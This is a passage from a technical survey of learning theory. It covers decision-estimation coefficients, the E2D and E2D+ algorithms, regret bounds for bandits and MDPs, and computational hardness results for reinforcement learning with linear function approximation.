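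$$\mathbb E_{p^t}[g^{M^\star}]=\mathbb E_{p^t}\big[g^{M^\star}-\gamma D^t\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{p^t}[D^t]\ \le\ \mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\hat M^t)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{p^t}[D^t],$$

because the true model is one of the opponent's options in the game. Summing over the rounds gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \le\ T\,\sup_{\bar M}\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Est}(T),$$

where $\mathrm{Est}(T)$ is the total estimation error $\sum_t\mathbb E_{p^t}[D^t]$ and the supremum covers all guesses that the estimation method may produce.

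For a finite class, the guess can be a mixture of all the models, each weighted by the probability it assigned to the past data. The true model starts with weight $1/|\mathcal M|$. After each round, the logarithm of its weight rises on average by the KL divergence between the true outcome distribution and the guess, which is at least the squared Hellinger distance. Since no weight can exceed 1, the total rise is at most $\log|\mathcal M|$, so the expected total estimation error in squared Hellinger distance is too. The mixtures usually lie outside the class, so the upper bounds need improper reference models.

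Suppose exactly one of 100 arms is better than the rest by a known amount. The class then has 100 models, and $\log|\mathcal M|$ is 4.6. The coefficient is at most $25/\gamma$. Over a million rounds, the best $\gamma$ is about 2,330, and the expected regret is at most about 21,500, compared with $\sqrt{AT}=10{,}000$.

### Which round to trust

The 2023 version, E2D$^+$, solves the constrained game instead. The one-line analysis then fails because the constrained coefficient covers only models within a fixed distance of the guess. In a round where the true model lies further away, the solution has no guarantee. Foster and colleagues call this false exclusion. It can happen in any round because the estimation method limits only the sum of the errors, so a late guess may be worse than an early one.

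If only the final decision counts, the algorithm can test its guesses before choosing one. Let $\delta$ be the permitted failure rate and $L=\lceil\log_2(2/\delta)\rceil$, which is 6 for $\delta=0.05$. The algorithm splits the $T$ rounds into $L+1$ blocks of length $J$.

- In every round of the first block, it solves the risk game for the current guess at radius $\bar\varepsilon$. It plays the exploration distribution $q^t$ and stores the final distribution $p^t$.
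- It picks $L$ rounds of that block at random as candidates.
- It gives each candidate a block of its own, in which it plays the candidate's $q^t$ for all $J$ rounds and computes a fresh estimate of the model.
- It selects the candidate whose original guess is closest to its fresh estimate under $q^t$, and draws the final decision from that candidate's $p^t$.

The radius is $\bar\varepsilon=8\sqrt{L\,\mathrm{Est}/T}$, which makes the average squared error in the first block at most $\bar\varepsilon^2/32$. By Markov's inequality, the error is at most $\bar\varepsilon^2/16$ in at least half of the rounds, so very probably one of the candidates is such a round. Each fresh estimate is within $\bar\varepsilon^2/32$ of the truth, because all its data came from the distribution under which the test measures it. By the triangle inequality, the good candidate's two estimates differ by at most $\bar\varepsilon^2/4$.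 The selected candidate's estimates differ by no more than that, which puts its original guess within $\frac9{16}\bar\varepsilon^2$ of the truth. The true model was therefore inside the limit in that round, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{Risk}(T)\ \le\ \mathrm{pdec}^c_{\bar\varepsilon}(\mathcal M).$$

The constants are large. For the class with 100 arms and 100 models, the radius after a million rounds is still about 0.064, and the guarantee is only that the risk is at most about 0.64.

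A learner that wants low regret also pays for the rounds with bad guesses. For this case, E2D$^+$ works in epochs of doubling length. At the end of each epoch, it runs a similar test and keeps only the models that agree with the fresh estimate. All guesses in the next epoch are mixtures of the remaining models. The loss in any round splits into

$$g^{M^\star}(\pi)=\big[f^{M^\star}(\pi_{M^\star})-f^{\hat M}(\pi_{\hat M})\big]+g^{\hat M}(\pi)+\big[f^{\hat M}(\pi)-f^{M^\star}(\pi)\big].$$

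The first bracket is small because of the test. The middle term is small because the adversary in the regret game may choose the reference model, so the learner must do well even when its own guess is the true model. The last bracket is at most the Hellinger distance, and it sums to order $\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Est}}$ over all rounds. The regret is therefore small even if the true model is wrongly excluded. If the coefficient does not shrink too quickly with the radius, the total regret is at most of order $T\log T\cdot\mathrm{dec}^c_{\bar\varepsilon}(\mathcal M)+\sqrt{T\,\mathrm{Est}}$, up to factors of $\log(1/\delta)$.

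### Two classes with the same bounds

For a finite class, the upper bound thus uses a radius of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal M|/T}$, while the lower bound uses $1/\sqrt T$. Chen and colleagues restate the gap as a number of rounds. Let $T_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathcal M,\Delta)$ be the value of $1/\varepsilon^2$ at which the constrained coefficient falls to $\Delta$. Up to logarithms, the number of rounds $T^\star$ needed for an average regret of $\Delta$ satisfies

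$$T_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathcal M,\Delta)\ \lesssim\ T^\star(\mathcal M,\Delta)\ \lesssim\ T_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathcal M,\Delta)\cdot\log|\mathcal M|.$$

For an infinite class with $d$ unknown parameters, the estimation error replaces $\log|\mathcal M|$ and is of order $d$, again up to logarithms. Take 100 unrelated arms and a linear bandit in 100 dimensions, with $\Delta=0.1$ and all constants set to one:

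| Class | Lower bound | Upper bound | True order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated arms | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Linear bandit, $d=100$ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two classes have the same exploration and estimation costs, but they require numbers of rounds at opposite ends of the range, so no formula that uses only these two costs can be right for both. The extra factor is necessary for the linear bandit but not for the unrelated arms, because a learner can leave most of those arms poorly estimated.

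### Convex classes

In 2024, Chen and colleagues replaced the cost of estimating the model with the cost of finding a good decision, which they measure by the logarithm of the fractional covering number $N$. Their result is sharpest for convex classes, which contain every mixture of their models. Under regularity conditions, with KL divergences bounded by a constant,

$$\max\big\{T_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathcal M,\Delta),\ \log N(\mathcal M,2\Delta)\big\}\ \lesssim\ T^\star(\mathcal M,\Delta)\ \lesssim\ T_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathcal M,\Delta)\cdot\log N(\mathcal M,\Delta/2),$$

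up to logarithms. A product of two numbers is at most the square of the larger one, which accounts for the quadratic gap if one ignores the small change in $\Delta$. For 100 arms $\log N$ is at most 4.6, and the upper bound in the table drops from 1,000,000 to 46,000. For the linear bandit $\log N$ is of order $d$, and the upper bound keeps its correct order.

Concave bandits show how much the replacement can gain. Their mean reward is a concave function of a point in a $d$-dimensional convex region, as when each extra unit of a drug helps less than the one before. Let $x^\star$ be the best point and $y$ any other point of the region. By concavity,

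$$f\big((1-\Delta)x^\star+\Delta y\big)\ \ge\ (1-\Delta)f(x^\star)+\Delta f(y)\ \ge\ f(x^\star)-\Delta$$

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The points on the left form a copy of the region, shrunk by a factor $\Delta$ towards $x^\star$, and it fills a fraction $\Delta^d$ of the volume. A uniformly random point is therefore within $\Delta$ of the best with probability at least $\Delta^d$, and $\log N\le d\log(1/\Delta)$. For $d=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$ this is 23, whereas the logarithm of the number of models is exponential in $d$, and $e^{10}$ is already about 22,000.

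For a class that is not convex, the upper bound contains $T_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for its convex hull, which can be far larger than $T_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for the class itself. In one example, each episode has 30 steps with two actions each. A hidden code gives the right action at each step, and one wrong action takes the learner off track for the rest of the episode. Only a learner still on track at the end gets a reward of 1. After each action the learner sees a red or green light. In every model in the class, a fixed rule for each step determines which colour means "on track". The learner therefore faces a deterministic MDP with at most 120 combinations of step, light and action, and can learn the whole model in at most 120 episodes. The convex hull also contains environments that draw a new rule for every episode. The lights are then noise, and finding the code takes on the order of $2^{30}$ episodes,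 about a billion.

A 2023 construction, cited by Chen and colleagues, rules out proving the upper bound with the coefficient of the class itself. It uses classes of partially observed MDPs, in which the learner sees only signals that depend on a hidden state. The number of rounds needed is not polynomial in $T_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathcal M)$ and the logarithm of the number of decisions, which is at least $\log N$. Since E2D$^+$ needs only about $T_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathcal M)\cdot\log|\mathcal M|$ rounds, $\log|\mathcal M|$ must be very large for these classes. Estimating the model can therefore require many rounds even when there are few decisions to choose from.

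### Estimating values instead of models

A model of an MDP includes all its transition probabilities, so $\log|\mathcal M|$ can grow with the number of states. Many algorithms avoid this dependence by estimating only value functions, and their regret depends on $\log|\mathcal F|$ instead, where $\mathcal F$ is the class of value functions. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) adapts E2D to work this way.

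Their version replaces the Hellinger distance with a discrepancy $D^\pi(\hat Q\,\|\,M)$, such as how badly a value function $\hat Q$ violates the Bellman equation of $M$ along the path of $\pi$. On its own, this change makes the coefficient too large to be useful. The remedy is optimistic estimation, a technique from Zhang. The estimation method draws $\hat Q$ at random and gives extra weight to functions that predict a high optimal reward. Write $\hat v$ for that prediction and $v^\star$ for the true optimal reward. The loss of $\pi$ is then

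$$v^\star-f^{M^\star}(\pi)=\big[\hat v-f^{M^\star}(\pi)-\gamma D^\pi(\hat Q\,\|\,M^\star)\big]+\gamma\Big[D^\pi(\hat Q\,\|\,M^\star)+\frac{v^\star-\hat v}\gamma\Big].$$

The learner chooses $p^t$ to make the first bracket small for every model, while the estimation method keeps the sum of the second brackets small. The opponent's model affects the game only through its reward for $\pi$ and the discrepancy, so the opponent can no longer gain by choosing a model with a high optimal reward at a decision the learner has not tried.

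Foster and colleagues show that optimistic estimation gives no improvement if the discrepancy used to measure estimation error is symmetric, as the Hellinger distance is. For asymmetric discrepancies, such as those based on the Bellman equation, the improvement can be very large. Their method covers bilinear classes, which include linear MDPs, but its regret grows faster than $\sqrt T$.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, divide the models into groups and have the learner estimate only which group contains the true model. With $K$ groups, the regret bound contains $\log K$ instead of $\log|\mathcal M|$. But the part of the bound due to exploration can grow to that of a class containing all mixtures of models within each group, because the learner no longer distinguishes between models in the same group.

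The 30-step example with the lights shows the trade-off. There are $2^{60}$ models, one for each code and set of colour rules, so $\log|\mathcal M|$ is about 42. Grouping the models by code halves this to 21, but each group then includes the mixture with random lights, and the number of episodes needed for exploration rises to about a billion.

Liu and colleagues group models by their optimal value functions and obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$ for MDPs in which both $Q^\star$ and the optimal state values $V^\star$ are linear in known features. The best earlier rate was $T^{2/3}$. With constants set to one, regret over a million episodes falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

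Later in 2025, the same authors removed optimism altogether. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, define a coefficient in which only information gain drives exploration. It is never larger than the optimistic one and is much smaller in some constructed examples. Together with better estimation methods, it improves the dependence on $T$:

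| Setting | Regret in 2022 | Regret in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear classes, estimating from the learner's own policy | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Bilinear classes, estimating with separate exploratory actions | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{7/9}$ |
| Bellman-complete MDPs | $T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt T$ |

The method in the last row is the first based on the coefficient to match the rate of older optimistic algorithms. It also handles MDPs with fixed transitions and rewards that an opponent may change in every episode, if the rewards are linear in known features. All these results are upper bounds. Liu and colleagues describe the trade-off between estimation and decision-making, and the gap between upper and lower bounds, as "largely unsolved".

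### When no model is exactly right

All the guarantees so far assume that the true model belongs to the class. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens this assumption by letting a model assign a convex set of outcome distributions to each decision. In every round, the environment may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on the past. A household robot could describe the motion of a cup with one distribution and the behaviour of a person with a large set of distributions. The learner competes with the best reward it could guarantee against the worst choices the true model allows.

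False exclusion is again an obstacle, because Appel and Kosoy found no way to control the regret on models that the constrained game leaves out. They therefore soften the limit. The opponent may give a model a weight of at most 1, and both the loss and the squared distance scale with the weight. A model at twice the permitted squared distance then still counts with half its loss. Under a compactness condition, the value of this "fuzzy" game is

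$$\min_{\gamma>0}\big\{\max(\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,0)+\gamma\varepsilon^2\big\},$$

with a version of the offset coefficient adapted to sets. For ordinary models, the same expression is the upper bound on the constrained coefficient that comes from the offset one.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds do not match, but they determine which classes allow regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha<1$. For finite robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, their regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ for the earlier bound. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret of order $\sqrt T$ with a polynomial dependence on $H$, $S$ and $A$.

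### Enough data but too little time

E2D has the same computational problem. A class with 100 yes-or-no parameters has $2^{100}$ models, and the estimation method described above keeps a weight for each. The algorithm must also solve a game over all models and decisions in every round. A better implementation can sometimes avoid this work, but for some problems no fast algorithm exists under standard assumptions, even though a polynomial number of samples is enough.

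TensorPlan solves MDPs in which both $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ are linear in known features, using polynomially many queries when the number of actions is constant. A 2022 result shows that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these MDPs unless NP = RP, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthens this to an exponential lower bound on running time.

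The construction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula in which each clause joins three variables or their negations. In the MDP, a state contains an assignment, and the actions change its variables one at a time. The episode ends when the assignment satisfies the formula or time runs out. The reward is 0 or 1, and its mean falls with the number of changes made and with the distance from a hidden satisfying assignment. The mean is built from low-degree polynomials, so the optimal values are linear in features that the learner can compute from the state. The hidden assignment appears only in the unknown vector $\theta$.

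If time runs out, the mean reward is exponentially small, so a program that does not know the hidden assignment can simulate this MDP for any learning algorithm by returning 0 in those cases. The algorithm almost never receives a different reward than it would in the real MDP. If it finds a good policy, following that policy leads to a satisfying assignment, so a fast learner would give a fast method for 3-SAT. Since the rewards contain almost no information, a learner that needs few samples must learn from the transitions and the features, and decoding them is the slow part.

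The randomized exponential time hypothesis states that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, Kane and colleagues show that with three actions no algorithm finds a good policy in time

$$\exp\big(\min\{d^{1/4},H^{1/4}\}\big),$$

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. They also give algorithms that take time $\exp(\min\{d,\sqrt H\})$, again up to such factors, so the problem is easy if either the dimension or the horizon is constant. The randomness of the rewards is essential. With deterministic rewards and transitions, a known algorithm takes time of order $dH$.

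If the values of every policy are linear in the features, a learner with a simulator can find a good policy in polynomial time. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assume linearity only for the policies in a given set and require the learner to do nearly as well as the best of them. If the set contains the policies that always take the action with the highest linear score, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard, even with a simulator. For softmax policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, the randomized exponential time hypothesis implies that the computing time grows at least like $\exp(d^{1/3})$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.
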